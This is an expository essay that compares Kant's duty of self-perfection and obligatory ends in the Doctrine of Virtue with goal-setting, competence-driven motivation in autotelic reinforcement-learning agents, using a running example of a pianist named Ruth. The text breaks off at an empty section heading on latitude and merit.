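# Kant's duty of self-perfection compared with competence-driven motivation in artificial agents

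## Kant's vocabulary of ends and duties, and agents that choose their own goals

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that people have a duty to develop their own abilities. On his view, someone who neglects a musical gift is failing to do something that reason requires of everyone. Machine learning researchers have built artificial agents that extend their abilities without anyone assigning them a task. One, a simulated robot arm run by an algorithm called CURIOUS, practises pushing a cube because its success rate at pushing is changing.

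Kant's duty requires a person to practise whether or not they feel like it. The robot arm practises because its program measures changes in performance and directs effort to where they occur. In both cases an agent gets better at things without an outsider choosing the exercise, and people call both "autonomous". How much the two have in common depends on what counts as greater ability in each case, and on what moves or binds the agent to seek it. A separate question is whether Kant's duty of self-improvement shows that reason can require a self-governing person to adopt a particular end. If it does, then governing oneself does not mean being free to pursue any end at all.

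### The Doctrine of Virtue

Kant set out the duty of self-perfection most fully in the Doctrine of Virtue (*Tugendlehre*), the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Twelve years earlier, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he had looked for the one principle behind all moral requirements. In the later book he works out the particular duties and sorts them by whether anyone may enforce them. The first part, the Doctrine of Right, covers duties that a state may back with coercion, such as keeping a contract. The Doctrine of Virtue covers the rest. Guyer (1998) points out in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* that these are most of our duties, because only some duties to other people, and no duties to ourselves, are fit for legal enforcement. The Doctrine of Virtue centres on two ends that Kant thinks everyone must adopt, one's own perfection and the happiness of others.

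Many English readers read the text in Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's Victorian translation, *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*. Abbott translated only the Preface and Introduction of the Doctrine of Virtue, as he explains in the preface to *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*. The Project Gutenberg copy is wrongly dated 1780, seventeen years before Kant published the original.

Abbott's phrase "elective will" means the power of choice, the capacity by which a person decides to do one thing or another. Kant distinguishes it from the will in a stricter sense, which he identifies with practical reason itself. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, he says that the will gives laws, while choice produces the principles on which a person actually acts, and that only choice can properly be called free.

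### Ends, maxims and inclinations

An example makes the rest of the vocabulary easier to follow. Ruth has a good ear for music, a piano, a comfortable job, and free evenings that she spends watching television. She resembles a well-off man in Kant's *Groundwork* who finds a talent in himself but prefers amusement to the trouble of cultivating it.

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant defines an **end** as an object of choice whose idea determines a person to act to produce it. If Ruth resolves to play a Schubert impromptu and sits down at the keyboard for that reason, playing it is her end. Wishing she could play it would not make it her end, because Kant counts a desire as choice only when the person is conscious that her action could bring the object about. Without that consciousness, he calls the desire a wish.

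Kant thinks the idea of a forced end is contradictory, because adopting an end is an act of freedom. Ruth's father could once have made her sit at the piano for an hour a day, but he could not have made playing well her end.

Some ends are things to respect, or at least not to act against, rather than things to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* borrows the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard's example of self-preservation. People rarely set out to produce it, but it is still an end of theirs because it keeps them from picking fights with mobsters.

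A **maxim** is the principle on which a person acts, including the end they act for. It has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". Ruth's maxim might be "When I have a free evening, I will watch television and leave the piano alone, in order to enjoy myself." A neighbour who also leaves her piano alone, but does so to sit with her sick mother, acts on a different maxim. Kant calls maxims subjective because they state what someone in fact wills. A practical law is a principle on which every rational being ought to act.

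**Inclination** is habitual desire that a person finds in themselves and has not adopted on grounds of reason. Ruth's attraction to the sofa is an inclination. A love of the piano would be one too, if she simply happened to have it, so inclination can favour what duty requires as well as oppose it. Kant says that such impulses affect human choice but do not determine it. A choice determined by sensuous impulse alone would be *arbitrium brutum*, or brute choice, which he attributes to animals.

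### Imperatives and the universal-law test

Kant calls the formula of a command of reason an imperative. Every imperative contains an "ought" and makes sense only for a will that might not comply. A perfectly good will, which Kant calls holy, would do the right thing of its own accord, so no "ought" would apply to it.

A **hypothetical imperative** presents an action as necessary for something else that the person wills. If Ruth has committed herself to accompanying her sister's choir in December, she ought to learn the accompaniments. Merely liking the idea would not create this requirement, and she can escape it by giving up the aim, although a promise to her sister would create a requirement of another kind. One class of hypothetical imperatives, the imperatives of skill, applies whether or not the end is good. In Kant's example, a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's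 instructions for killing him are of equal worth insofar as each serves its purpose perfectly. A second class gives advice about happiness, which Kant believes all human beings have as an end by nature, though none of them can say exactly what would make them happy.

A **categorical imperative** presents an action as necessary in itself, regardless of any further end. If the requirement to develop one's abilities is categorical, it applies even to someone who has no use for them.

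Kant thinks that there is at bottom just one categorical imperative, to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to be a universal law. He also gives a version in which the maxim becomes a law of nature. Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, among others, read this as a procedure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays it out in four steps:

1. Ruth states her maxim.
2. She recasts it as a law of nature, so that everyone in her position necessarily spends free evenings on amusement and leaves their gifts alone.
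3. She considers whether she can so much as conceive of acting on her maxim in a world with that law.
4. If she can, she considers whether she could rationally will to do so.

Someone who borrows money on a promise they do not mean to keep acts on a maxim that fails at the third step. If everybody in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, so a false promise could no longer secure a loan. A maxim that fails at this step yields a *perfect duty*, which allows no exception for the sake of inclination. A maxim that passes the third step but fails the fourth yields an *imperfect duty*, a requirement to pursue some end at least sometimes and to some extent. Kant places the neglect of talents in this second group. He concedes that a world of idlers could exist but argues that a rational being cannot will it. Commentators disagree about how he reaches that second claim.

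### Humanity, autonomy and heteronomy

In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant connects the duty of self-perfection with **humanity**, his technical term for the power to set oneself an end. He writes that this power distinguishes human beings from other animals, so the term here means neither kindness nor the human species. Ruth exercises this power when she decides to learn the impromptu, and again if she decides after a month that the cello would suit her better.

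The *Groundwork* gives this power a special standing in a second formulation of the categorical imperative: treat humanity, in yourself as much as in anyone else, never merely as a means but always at the same time as an end. The formula allows the choir to use Ruth as its accompanist if she has agreed to play, but not to trick her into it. The words "in yourself" allow for duties that Ruth owes to herself rather than to the choir or an audience. Humanity limits what she may do in pursuit of her other ends. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, it is also something to cultivate, much as a person whose end is to be a pianist realises that end by playing, not by making a separate product.

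**Autonomy** comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". In Kant's sense, a will is autonomous when it is bound by a law that it gives itself through reason. The laws of a free state have authority over its citizens because the citizens or their representatives made them, whereas rules imposed by an occupying army express someone else's will. Kant thinks the moral law has authority over a rational person in roughly the way a free state's laws have authority over its citizens.

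The opposite condition is **heteronomy**, which Kant says results whenever the will looks for its law in anything other than the fitness of its maxims to be universal law. If Ruth regards practising the piano as binding only because her father insisted on it, the authority lies outside her will. If she regards it as binding only because she loves it, Kant counts this principle as heteronomous too. Her love is her own in the everyday sense, but reason did not lay it down, and a requirement based on it would lapse if she got bored. Kant doesn't object to her enjoying the piano, only to making enjoyment the source of the obligation.

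The law one gives oneself must hold for every rational being, so one cannot make it up. Ruth, for example, cannot exempt people who share her tastes.

### Reward, policies and goals

**Reinforcement learning** is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard set-up. At each moment the agent and its surroundings are in some *state*, which for the simulated arm would include the positions of the joints and the cube. The agent takes an *action*, such as a small movement, and a new state follows with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A *reward function* then assigns a number, the **reward**, to the transition, and this definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

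Training aims to maximize total reward over a whole episode. Designers often give later rewards less weight, so that the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The agent learns a **policy**, a function that takes the current state and returns the next action. It usually receives only the rewards for the transitions it goes through, not the function that generates them.

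So far, this scheme has a reward but not multiple goals. To add them, Colas and colleagues start from a psychological definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. They formalise a goal as a pair, g = (z, R). Here z is a compact representation of the goal, such as the coordinates of a spot on the table, and R is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. A simple R would return 1 when the cube is on the spot and 0 otherwise. The policy now takes both the state and the goal representation as inputs, so the same arm in the same position moves differently depending on which goal is active. A *skill* is a goal together with a policy for reaching it.

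This resembles Kant's definition of an end, since in both a representation of something not yet actual guides the action that brings it about. However, the pair has no separate term for the psychologists' word "committed", and only the fact that z feeds into the policy corresponds to it. Kant's definition also requires that someone has made the object their end.

### Intrinsic motivation, and agents that set themselves goals

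In the usual multi-goal problem, engineers list the goals and supply the functions that measure their achievement. People, especially children, often explore without being given goals or expecting a reward. Psychologists attribute this to intrinsic motivation. In machine learning, the term means a signal that the agent computes internally, such as novelty or progress, to guide its behaviour without an external task reward.

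Colas and colleagues divide these signals into two families. **Knowledge-based** motivation concerns prediction. The agent compares what happens with what its model predicted, and the signal rewards surprise, novelty, information gain or improved prediction. Designers often add such a signal where outside rewards are rare, to keep the agent exploring until it finds one. This process does not require a goal. **Competence-based** motivation concerns control, and the signal rewards the agent for achieving goals that it has generated itself.

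A child at Ruth's piano who bangs on the keys to hear what comes out, and moves on once the sounds grow predictable, behaves like a knowledge-based agent. A child who picks a tune from the radio and practices until she can play it behaves like a competence-based agent. Researchers use the phrase "learning progress" for both kinds of agent, which can cause confusion because it may mean getting better at predicting sounds or at playing tunes. The robot arm is competence-based, since its success rate on goals guides its practice.

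An **autotelic** agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", represents, generates, pursues and masters its own goals. Colas and colleagues reserve the word for agents that are both intrinsically motivated and goal-conditioned. This excludes agents that only seek novelty and agents that work through an engineer's list of targets.

### Two senses of "autonomy"

Engineers call agents that choose their own goals autonomous, but they don't mean what Kant meant. Totschnig (2019) observes in *Fully autonomous AI* that in robotics the word generally means the capacity to operate without human guidance. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense, although its purpose, to get somewhere safely and efficiently, is fixed in advance. An autotelic agent also selects its goals without human direction. Both are autonomous *in the engineering sense*, a qualifier worth keeping so that "autonomy" alone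 can refer to Kant's concept.

Totschnig contrasts the robotics usage of "autonomy" with Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law, which he takes to mean deciding for oneself on a goal or principle of action. He argues that an artificial agent could in principle do this, against writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hold that no agent can rationally change its final goal because the change would defeat that goal. Totschnig's reading is looser than Kant's idea, because one can decide on a goal without giving oneself a law. Someone who picks a programme to watch, for example, decides on a goal but may do so on an entirely heteronomous principle.

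The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) recommends calling robots "independently functional" rather than "autonomous", because programming and external inputs determine what a robot does, whereas autonomy requires self-legislation, responsibility and free will. The recommendation is sensible, but the argument for it is shaky. If determination by prior causes excludes self-legislation, it threatens Ruth's autonomy as well as the robot's. Some interpreters of Kant also hold that an act can have sufficient physical causes and still be free.

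The content of Kant's concept of autonomy provides a firmer distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an autonomous agent recognises unconditional requirements as coming from its own reason, and can act on them whatever else it wants. The definitions of reward, policy, goal and intrinsic motivation do not require an agent to do either. An agent can therefore satisfy all of them, as the cube-pushing arm does, without anyone having asked whether it is autonomous in Kant's sense.

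## Ends that reason requires a person to adopt

Most familiar moral requirements, such as keeping promises and not stealing, concern conduct. In the Introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue (1797), Kant argues that reason can also require people to have a particular aim, regardless of what they want. He calls such an aim an **end that is also a duty**. (Some recent commentators say "obligatory end".) Trampota (2013), in *The Concept and Necessity of an End in Ethics*, finds the idea in none of Kant's earlier writings and considers it perhaps the linchpin of the Doctrine of Virtue.

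A duty to adopt an end applies first to what a person is trying to achieve, and to her actions only through that. If Ruth practised the piano every evening only because a flatmate paid her to, she would not have met the duty, because she would not have adopted the end of improving her abilities. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, describe such duties as duties to have certain ends and to adopt maxims that fit them.

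### Force and self-constraint

Every duty involves constraint, but nobody else, not even her father, can force Ruth to adopt an end. Kant concludes that she can have a duty to adopt one only if she can constrain herself to do so.

Kant finds no contradiction in reason requiring a person to adopt an end, because she still sets the end herself. She is constrained in that she has to overcome her own resistance, since human beings recognise the authority of the moral law but often obey it unwillingly.

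Kant holds that a person is freer the less others can force him physically and the more the mere idea of duty can move him. He illustrates this with a man who will not give up some enjoyment, however much others warn that it will harm him. When the man finds that it would mean neglecting an official duty or a sick father, he gives it up at once, though very reluctantly. Kant thinks the man proves his freedom most fully by being unable to resist duty.

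Kant defines virtue as the strength to constrain oneself by the thought of the duty itself, and he says this strength shows only in the obstacles it can overcome. Ruth would not be showing virtue in this sense if she turned off the television because she dreaded embarrassing herself at the December concert, since one inclination would be constraining another.

Wood (2009) also claims that others *must not* enforce ethical duties, because doing so would violate the rights of the person they coerced. This claim is distinct from Kant's point about impossibility. If a town fined residents who let their talents go to waste, the fines might well get people to practice the piano. Wood's claim about rights is an objection to such fines, but Kant's point is not, because practicing is an action rather than the adoption of an end.

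### From duty to ends

Kant relates ends to duties in two ways. In law, he starts from whatever ends people have. A landlord may let a flat for profit or to keep a nephew close by, but legal duties limit how he does so, because his freedom must be compatible with everyone else's under a universal law.

Kant argues that ethics cannot start from the ends people happen to have, because those ends come from experience and inclination. Rules based on them would amount to advice on how to get what one wants, and could not produce an unconditional "ought." He therefore starts with the concept of duty and asks which ends people ought to have.

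Kant makes the same contrast when he writes that ethics gives laws for maxims and not for actions. Many maxims pass the universal-law test and are therefore permissible. Ruth could spend her free evenings gardening or learning the cello, but she doesn't have to do either. An end that is also a duty, however, makes a certain kind of maxim compulsory. Trampota describes this as the difference between the maxims a person can have and those she should have. She still largely decides how, and how much, to act for that end.

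Kant also thinks that people should do their duty because it is their duty. This demand applies to every dutiful act, including paying a tax bill. By itself, it concerns the motive and does not require any particular end. Kant reserves the phrase "duty of virtue" for duties to adopt an end.

### The argument from free action

At the end of section I of the Introduction, Kant concedes that a concept can be free of contradiction and still apply to nothing, and asks how an end that is also a duty is possible. Earlier in the section, he explains that he wants such ends because inclinations tempt people towards ends that may conflict with duty, and he believes that reason can check these inclinations only by setting up an opposing moral end. This argument is important in Trampota's reading, but he observes that needing required ends does not show that there are any.

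Kant tries to show it in section III. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every action has an end.
2. Nobody can have an end without making it their own, so adopting an end is a free act and not an effect of nature.
3. If no end were a duty, every end would be valid only as a means to some other end.
4. In that case there could be no categorical imperative.
5. There is a categorical imperative, since without one there would be no moral philosophy.
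6. So at least one end is also a duty.

The first two steps follow fairly directly from Kant's definition of an end. If adopting an end is a free act, a command to adopt one makes sense, unlike a command to digest food, but whether any such command exists depends on the remaining steps. The fifth step will not persuade anyone who doubts that morality makes unconditional demands, but Kant is not addressing that person here.

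Step 3 seems false if it is about which ends people want for their own sake. Ruth watches television because she enjoys it, and she does not want the enjoyment as a means to anything. But Kant is writing about which ends are *valid*, and he may mean something different by that. Ruth has a reason to enjoy the programme only because she happens to want to, and someone with different tastes has no such reason. On this reading, Step 3 means that without required ends, every end would be only conditionally valid. "Means" is then an odd word, unless Kant thinks of all such ends as contributing to happiness.

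Step 4 is harder to defend, because an imperative can hold unconditionally just by ruling things out. For example, "Make no false promises, whatever you are after" forbids a class of maxims without giving anyone an end to pursue. Kant can hardly deny that such requirements exist, because his own account of law consists of them.

A defender of the argument could go back to step 1. Suppose Ruth keeps an awkward promise to the choir against all her inclinations. Keeping the promise is an action, so it has an end. If all her ends came from inclination, she would be keeping it to get something she wanted, perhaps a good reputation, and would have no reason to keep it once she stopped caring about her reputation. For the requirement to keep the promise to be unconditional, reason has to supply an end that she can act for. This is probably the best case for step 4, and it would explain why Kant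 opens with the claim that every action has an end.

This still falls short of what Kant needs, because the end could be one to respect rather than promote. Ruth might keep her promise because the singers are people whom she must not deceive. She could fully respect that end without making them happier or herself more accomplished. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes humanity as an end in this negative sense, even though his examples there include developing one's talents and helping others. Trampota reports that Herbert Paton attributed this mismatch to imprecision, while Lewis White Beck saw a tension that runs through all of Kant's moral philosophy.

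Even if all six steps were sound, they would show only that there is at least one required end, and Kant gives no reason in section III for thinking that it is self-perfection.

### The argument from indifference

In section IX, Kant writes that a person has a duty to make human beings in general her end. A ban on using herself or others merely as means is not enough, he argues, because she could comply with it and still be indifferent to everybody. The supreme principle of the Doctrine of Virtue, as he states it, requires her to act on a maxim whose ends it could be a universal law for everyone to have.

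Kant says that this principle cannot be proved but can be justified from pure practical reason. Practical reason is a power of setting ends. Every maxim includes an end, so a reason that took no interest in ends could not determine anyone's maxims and therefore would not be practical. Kant concludes that whatever can be an end for human beings, in relation to themselves or to others, is an end for pure practical reason.

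Kant seems to have regarded the argument in section IX as the main one. In section X, he says that the principle of ethics, unlike the principle of law, cannot be extracted from the concept of outer freedom, and he refers the reader back to section IX for how such a principle is possible. The later argument improves on the one in section III because it concerns ends that people must actively care about and gives some indication of what those ends are, since they have to do with human beings, including oneself.

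Kant's argument is weakest where it moves from some ends to all of them. Reason could not guide action if it were indifferent to every end, but it does not follow that reason must take an interest in everything that could be an end. Taken literally, the conclusion would require people to adopt a poisoner's end as well as a doctor's. Kant presumably means only ends that could be universal law, but those include stamp collecting, which nobody has a duty to take up.

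It is also unclear whose ends Ruth must care about. Her reason must be concerned with her own ends if it is to guide her, but it does not obviously have to be concerned with her neighbour's. Kant could reply that pure practical reason is the same in everyone and does not favour the person using it. His argument would then depend mostly on this claim, which he does not defend in section IX.

A narrower version of the argument seems more promising. Perhaps reason can be indifferent to some of the ends people set, but not to the *power* of setting them. Practical reason is that power, so it would be odd for it to be indifferent to itself. This version would exclude stamp collecting and provide the positive end missing from section III, but it would still need a further premise to get from the power in oneself to the power in other people. Section IX therefore repairs the first argument only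 in part, and only on a reading that Kant does not spell out.

### Trampota's and Herman's reconstructions

Trampota starts from Kant's remark in section VI that in ethics one has to think of the moral law as the law of one's own will, and not of will in general, which could be someone else's. Trampota thinks that required ends follow from this. He divides Kant's moral philosophy into an ascent and a descent. In the *Groundwork*, Kant ascends to the supreme principle of morality by setting aside every particular end, so humanity can appear there only as a limit. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he descends by applying the principle to human choice, which always has an object. When he applies it to outward dealings between people, he gets law. When a person applies it to her own willing, it governs the ends she sets, and she must be able to will her choice of ends as a law for everyone.

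This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two books. It also explains how Kant could have unconditional prohibitions in law and required ends in ethics, since both result from applying one principle to two fields. It is less clear whether it shows that there *must* be required ends. If Ruth's ends need only be fit for universal law, she again has many permissible ends and no compulsory ones.

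Trampota can go further by using the argument he finds in the *Groundwork*, that nobody can will indifference to their own talents, or to other people's need for help, as a universal law, so the opposite maxims are necessary. He acknowledges that this argument assumes that human beings act for ends, as well as certain facts about their nature, such as their dependence on one another. The argument also has a logical gap. A person can give up a policy of neglect without adopting a policy of cultivation, just as someone can have no rule against answering letters without making correspondence an aim. Kant might answer that a person who leaves her talents unused year after year is acting on a maxim of neglect even if she has never put it into words. That is plausible for Ruth, but it would not show that everyone who lacks the end is acting on such a maxim.

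Herman (2007), in *Obligatory Ends*, makes a bolder claim for section III, reading Kant as holding that there would be no free actions without required ends. She explains this by comparing the will to powers that come with a role. A teacher's power to assign grades, for example, is partly defined by a standard of merit. A teacher who takes a bribe for a good grade misuses that power but still exercises it, whereas a passer-by who writes "B" on an essay has not graded it.

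On Herman's account, the will is the power to act for reasons, and it too has a built-in standard of correctness. Nobody can opt out of willing the way a teacher can resign from teaching. Everyone who acts therefore has the end of willing correctly, including people who choose badly and people who have never thought about it.

The duty of self-perfection then follows because developing one's abilities is a means to willing correctly. People overlook things and tend to treat their own case as an exception. Someone whose end is to will correctly must guard against such mistakes, and because these can occur in any area of life, the precautions must be general. Herman mentions abilities such as gathering information, imagining, deliberating and governing oneself, and ways of living that maintain them.

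This gives step 3 a new defence. On Herman's reading, wanting something is never enough to give a person a reason to pursue it. Ruth has a reason to enjoy an evening's television because enjoyment is good for a creature who has to think and choose, and a life without pleasure makes both harder. Herman accepts that people go to the cinema to enjoy themselves, not to maintain their rational abilities. She uses the required end only to explain why enjoying themselves is worth doing. Without some such standard, she thinks, no desire would amount to a reason.

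Many readers will object that a harmless desire seems to give someone a reason, if only a small one. Herman acknowledges how far the view departs from ordinary speech. On Kant's account, a person who wants to cause someone pain has no reason at all to hit him, whereas most people would say that the person has a bad reason. A critic could also accept that acting for reasons requires a standard but propose a modest one, such as taking effective means to what one wants. Herman would reply that a will whose standard came from its desires would not be free, because a free will must supply its own. Her reconstruction is more tightly argued than anything in section III, but it depends on that demanding conception of freedom.

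The argument from willing correctly may also not establish all of Kant's duty of natural perfection, which covers powers of body as well as mind. The abilities that Herman derives are mainly those of reasoning and moral judgement, and she thinks that people develop most of them in the ordinary course of work, play and friendship, without "endless sequences of self-improvement classes". Ruth could keep her judgement in good order by doing the choir's accounts, without ever playing the piano.

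### Why one's own perfection and other people's happiness

Kant holds that reason requires a person to adopt two ends, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. Baron and Fahmy point out that the German phrases (*eigene Vollkommenheit, fremde Glückseligkeit*) almost rhyme. Kant names these ends before arguing for them. He leaves out one's own happiness because he thinks everyone already pursues it.

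Trampota proposes a rationale that fits the narrower version of the argument in section IX. He suggests that both ends concern the capacity to set ends. Ruth can maintain her own capacity by developing her powers, so that she stays able to set herself new ends from scratch. He takes this to be the heart of Kant's idea of perfection, and contrasts it with becoming a perfect human being of some definite type. Ruth cannot set other people's ends for them, but she can help them achieve the ends they have set, and finite, needy beings rely on such help.

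Kant also gives a separate argument in section VIII for making the happiness of others an end. People's self-love comes with a need for others to love them and, in a crisis, to help them. By counting on this love and help, they make themselves an end for other people. They can expect this maxim to bind others only if it holds as a universal law, and then they must also make other people their ends.

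Herman also begins with the conditions of a person's own rational willing, but argues differently. Children become able to reason and act through their relationships with others, and adults still depend on the good sense of those around them. Everyone therefore has strong reason to care about other people's rational abilities, and people mostly affect those abilities by affecting each other's happiness. Herman denies that this makes the duty to others a matter of self-interest, because even someone who stood to gain from another person's poor reasoning could not think it good in general to gain in that way. A reader who does not accept this last point will find it hard to extend the argument to a stranger whose reasoning will never affect their own life.

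### Teaching and another person's perfection

Kant insists that the two ends, one's own perfection and the happiness of others, cannot be swapped for one's own happiness and the perfection of others. It would be a contradiction, he says, to make another person's perfection one's end and consider it a duty to promote it. A person's perfection consists in being able to set his own end according to his own concept of duty. Since only he can do this, nobody else can have a duty to do it for him.

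Teaching looks like a counterexample to Kant's claim that one person cannot make another's perfection their end. Suppose Ruth takes music lessons from Clara. Clara corrects her fingering, chooses pieces slightly too hard for her, and plainly wants her to become a better musician. Ruth's improvement meets Kant's definition of an end for Clara as well as for Ruth.

Kant argues that it is a contradiction to make another person's perfection one's end. His argument works if making something one's end means achieving it alone, but he does not apply that standard to happiness. He thinks everyone has a duty to promote their neighbours' happiness, even though nobody can feel satisfied on a neighbour's behalf. If contributing is enough there, it is hard to see why aiming to contribute to someone's perfection would be a contradiction.

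Trampota, drawing on Kant's contemporary Johann Heinrich Tieftrunk, argues that happiness depends on a person's receptivity, or how things affect them, so other people can supply some of it. On this view, a person must bring about their own perfection, in the sense that matters for ethics, through their own activity, and others can contribute only indirectly.

For skills, though, the indirect contribution can be very large. Ruth's father might have improved her sight-reading by making her practise for an hour a day, even if she had never cared about it. Kant writes that people should make up for their ignorance through instruction, which usually comes from someone else. He also recognises a duty not to tempt others into acts for which their conscience will later torment them. This duty would be pointless if one person could not affect another's moral condition.

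His claim is much stronger when it concerns moral perfection. Clara can explain why it would be wrong to let the choir down, and she can set a good example. But she cannot keep Ruth's promise for her, let alone act from Ruth's sense of duty. If Ruth turned up only because Clara had shamed her, she would have done the right thing without the motive that moral perfection consists in.

Baron and Fahmy read Kant as allowing help like Clara's. A person can get help from her friends, they suggest, as long as she initiates and directs the process and they help her attain her own ends. If Ruth asked for the lessons, Clara can regard them as part of promoting Ruth's happiness, which is already a required end. If Clara pressed unwanted lessons on Ruth, Baron and Fahmy would object that she failed to respect Ruth as a rational being. Their objection is reasonable, but it differs from Kant's because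 it implies that the attempt is wrong, not that it is impossible.

Children fit the scheme less well. Baron and Fahmy accept that a good parent shapes a child's conduct and character, and that adults may promote ends the child does not yet endorse, so that the child can later set and pursue ends of their own. They count this as promoting the child's future happiness. Herman mentions a child who wants to learn the guitar to impress friends, and notes that the adults who arrange the lessons are not promoting the end of impressing friends. In both cases the adults seem to be aiming at the child's abilities, including the ability to set ends, and it is natural to call that an interest in the child's perfection.

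The defensible part of Kant's claim is that one person cannot adopt an end for another, and so cannot have a duty to bring about another's perfection. But a duty to help others perfect themselves involves no contradiction. If people must develop themselves because the power to set ends deserves cultivation, then the same reason counts in favour of helping others, since they have this power too. Respect for other adults would limit how anyone could carry out this duty.

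### Making a required end one's own

Ruth has to adopt the end herself, since Clara cannot do it for her, and resolving to practise may not be enough. Fahmy (2010) argues in *Kantian Practical Love* that adopting a required end is a process with two parts. A person commits to a policy of promoting the end, and she works on her attitudes, feelings and desires until she regards the end as truly her own.

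Fahmy's evidence comes from Kant's discussion of envy, ingratitude and malice, vices that are opposed to love of other people even when no harmful act results. A man might give generously to his neighbours but be miserable whenever things go well for them. He has a policy of helping, but it would be strange to say that he has made their happiness his end.

Fahmy builds on Christine Korsgaard's observation that required ends are harder to adopt than optional ones. When an end comes from inclination, the person is already disposed to see the world in terms of it, as a hungry person notices bakeries. When reason prescribes an end, the person's feelings may not help in this way, and he or she may manage to adopt it only gradually and incompletely. Korsgaard treats the appropriate feelings as a natural result of making the end one's own. Fahmy thinks this leaves the change in feeling unexplained,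 and proposes that bringing it about is part of the duty.

This does not require anyone to feel something on command. Kant says a duty to feel love would be absurd, and Fahmy agrees that a person can only strive for the right disposition. One method is practice. Kant holds that someone who often succeeds in helping another person eventually comes to love them. Fahmy adds reflection, for instance on how everyone is vulnerable to misfortune and needs other people's help to achieve their ends.

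Fahmy's case concerns the happiness of others, and she does not work out an equivalent for self-perfection. Ruth might be comparable to the envious benefactor if she practised every night while despising each sign of progress, but not if she simply found scales tedious. Kant expects duty to meet with resistance, and the man in his example gives up his enjoyment for his sick father very reluctantly. If adopting an end meant getting rid of all reluctance, hardly anyone would have adopted one. Fahmy's view avoids this result because she regards the cultivation of feeling as never finished.

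Kant also rejects the idea that virtue is just a long-standing habit of good actions. He says that unless the habit comes from firm and considered principles, it is like a mechanism and gives no security against new temptations. If Ruth practises every evening only because she is used to it, she could stop when she finds a television series she would rather watch.

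## The duty to develop one's natural capacities

Kant divides one's own perfection into **natural perfection**, the developed state of a person's powers of mind and body, and **moral perfection**, doing one's duty because it is one's duty. Skill at the piano, knowledge of chemistry and physical strength all belong to natural perfection. Kant holds that people owe it to themselves to develop these powers, even if they never benefit from them.

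Kant sketches the duty in the Introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue and returns to it in §§19 and 20 of the main text, which J. W. Semple translated in *The Metaphysic of Ethics*.

### Which powers a person must develop

Kant distinguishes two meanings of "perfection". A piano is perfect in the first sense if no part is missing, and in the second if its properties suit some end, such as filling a concert hall with sound. There is only one way to be complete, but a piano can suit many ends, and so can a person. The duty concerns the second sense and covers only what a person can bring about by acting, so being born with a good ear does not fulfil any part of it.

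Ruth's ear for music does not oblige her to play the piano in particular. The idle man in the *Groundwork* has a talent, but in the Doctrine of Virtue Kant writes about capacities in general. So people with no striking gifts have the duty too, and Ruth could satisfy it by learning Portuguese or bookkeeping.

Kant sorts the capacities into powers of spirit, mind and body (mind, soul and body in Semple's translation). Powers of spirit are those a person can exercise through reason alone. Kant gives mathematics, logic and the metaphysics of morals as examples of what they produce. Powers of mind, such as memory and imagination, follow rules that the understanding prescribes and depend partly on experience. They produce learning and taste. Kant recommends gymnastics for the body, since a person needs a working body to achieve any end.

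Kant ranks the understanding highest, because it supplies a person's concepts, including the concept of duty. In §20 he still lets each person decide which powers to develop and in what proportion, according to the kind of life she would like and her estimate of her own abilities. She may take up a craft, go into trade or join a learned profession.

Kant's general principle, stated in section VIII of the Introduction, is to cultivate one's powers so as to be fit for any ends one may come across, since one cannot know which will become one's own. A ten-year-old who knew she would spend her life tuning pianos could train for that alone. But people keep setting themselves new ends, so they need abilities that will serve ends they have not yet thought of.

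Kant describes the duty as cultivating one's faculties for ends that reason sets before us. This is slightly narrower than "any ends," which might seem to include picking pockets. Still, abilities cannot be sorted neatly into good and bad, because the same dexterity is useful to a pianist and a pickpocket. Kant can say that a person should develop dexterity and that other duties forbid using it to steal.

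Kant also says that people have a duty to be useful to the world. He counts this as something Ruth owes to herself, because being useful belongs to the worth of the humanity in her own person, which she should not degrade. He adds that the need to earn a living cannot create an obligation by itself, so a large inheritance would not release her. He doesn't say that she must choose the *most* useful occupation, and it makes better sense to read him as setting a minimum. Otherwise a pianist would have to retrain whenever there was a shortage of nurses, which would leave little of the free choice he grants in the same paragraph.

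Kant argues in §19 that even if Ruth is content with the few abilities she already has, her contentment needs a justification from reason. Someone who can set her own ends should freely decide how far to develop her powers rather than leave it to instinct. Ruth might have good grounds for stopping where she is, but she needs to have thought about it.

### How moral perfection differs

Moral perfection has two parts, which Kant connects with the biblical commands to be holy and to be perfect. Holiness here means purity of motive, so that a person does her duty from the moral law alone. Perfection means fulfilling all her duties. Human beings reach neither, and can only make progress towards them.

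Ruth can check that she has learned the Schubert impromptu by playing it, but she has no comparable way to check her motives. Suppose she keeps her promise to accompany the choir on a wet evening when she would rather stay at home. Perhaps she went because she was looking forward to the company afterwards. Kant thinks that nobody can see far enough into their own heart to be certain, even once, that their motive was pure. What a person takes for virtue may be a lack of nerve, and many people have led blameless lives only because they were lucky to escape temptation.

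A person can also have a great deal of one kind of perfection, natural or moral, and little of the other. An accomplished surgeon, for example, may be a scoundrel. But the two are connected, because Kant describes natural perfection as developing the power to meet the requirements of duty in general. If Ruth wants to help a neighbour who has collapsed, she can do more if she has learned first aid.

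Kant treats natural and moral perfection as duties that allow some leeway, but for different reasons. Natural perfection allows it because people lead different lives and may choose to develop different abilities. The goal of moral perfection is the same for everyone and strictly required. Its leeway comes from human frailty, because a person can have a duty to strive for complete purity but not to achieve it.

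### Latitude, merit and vice

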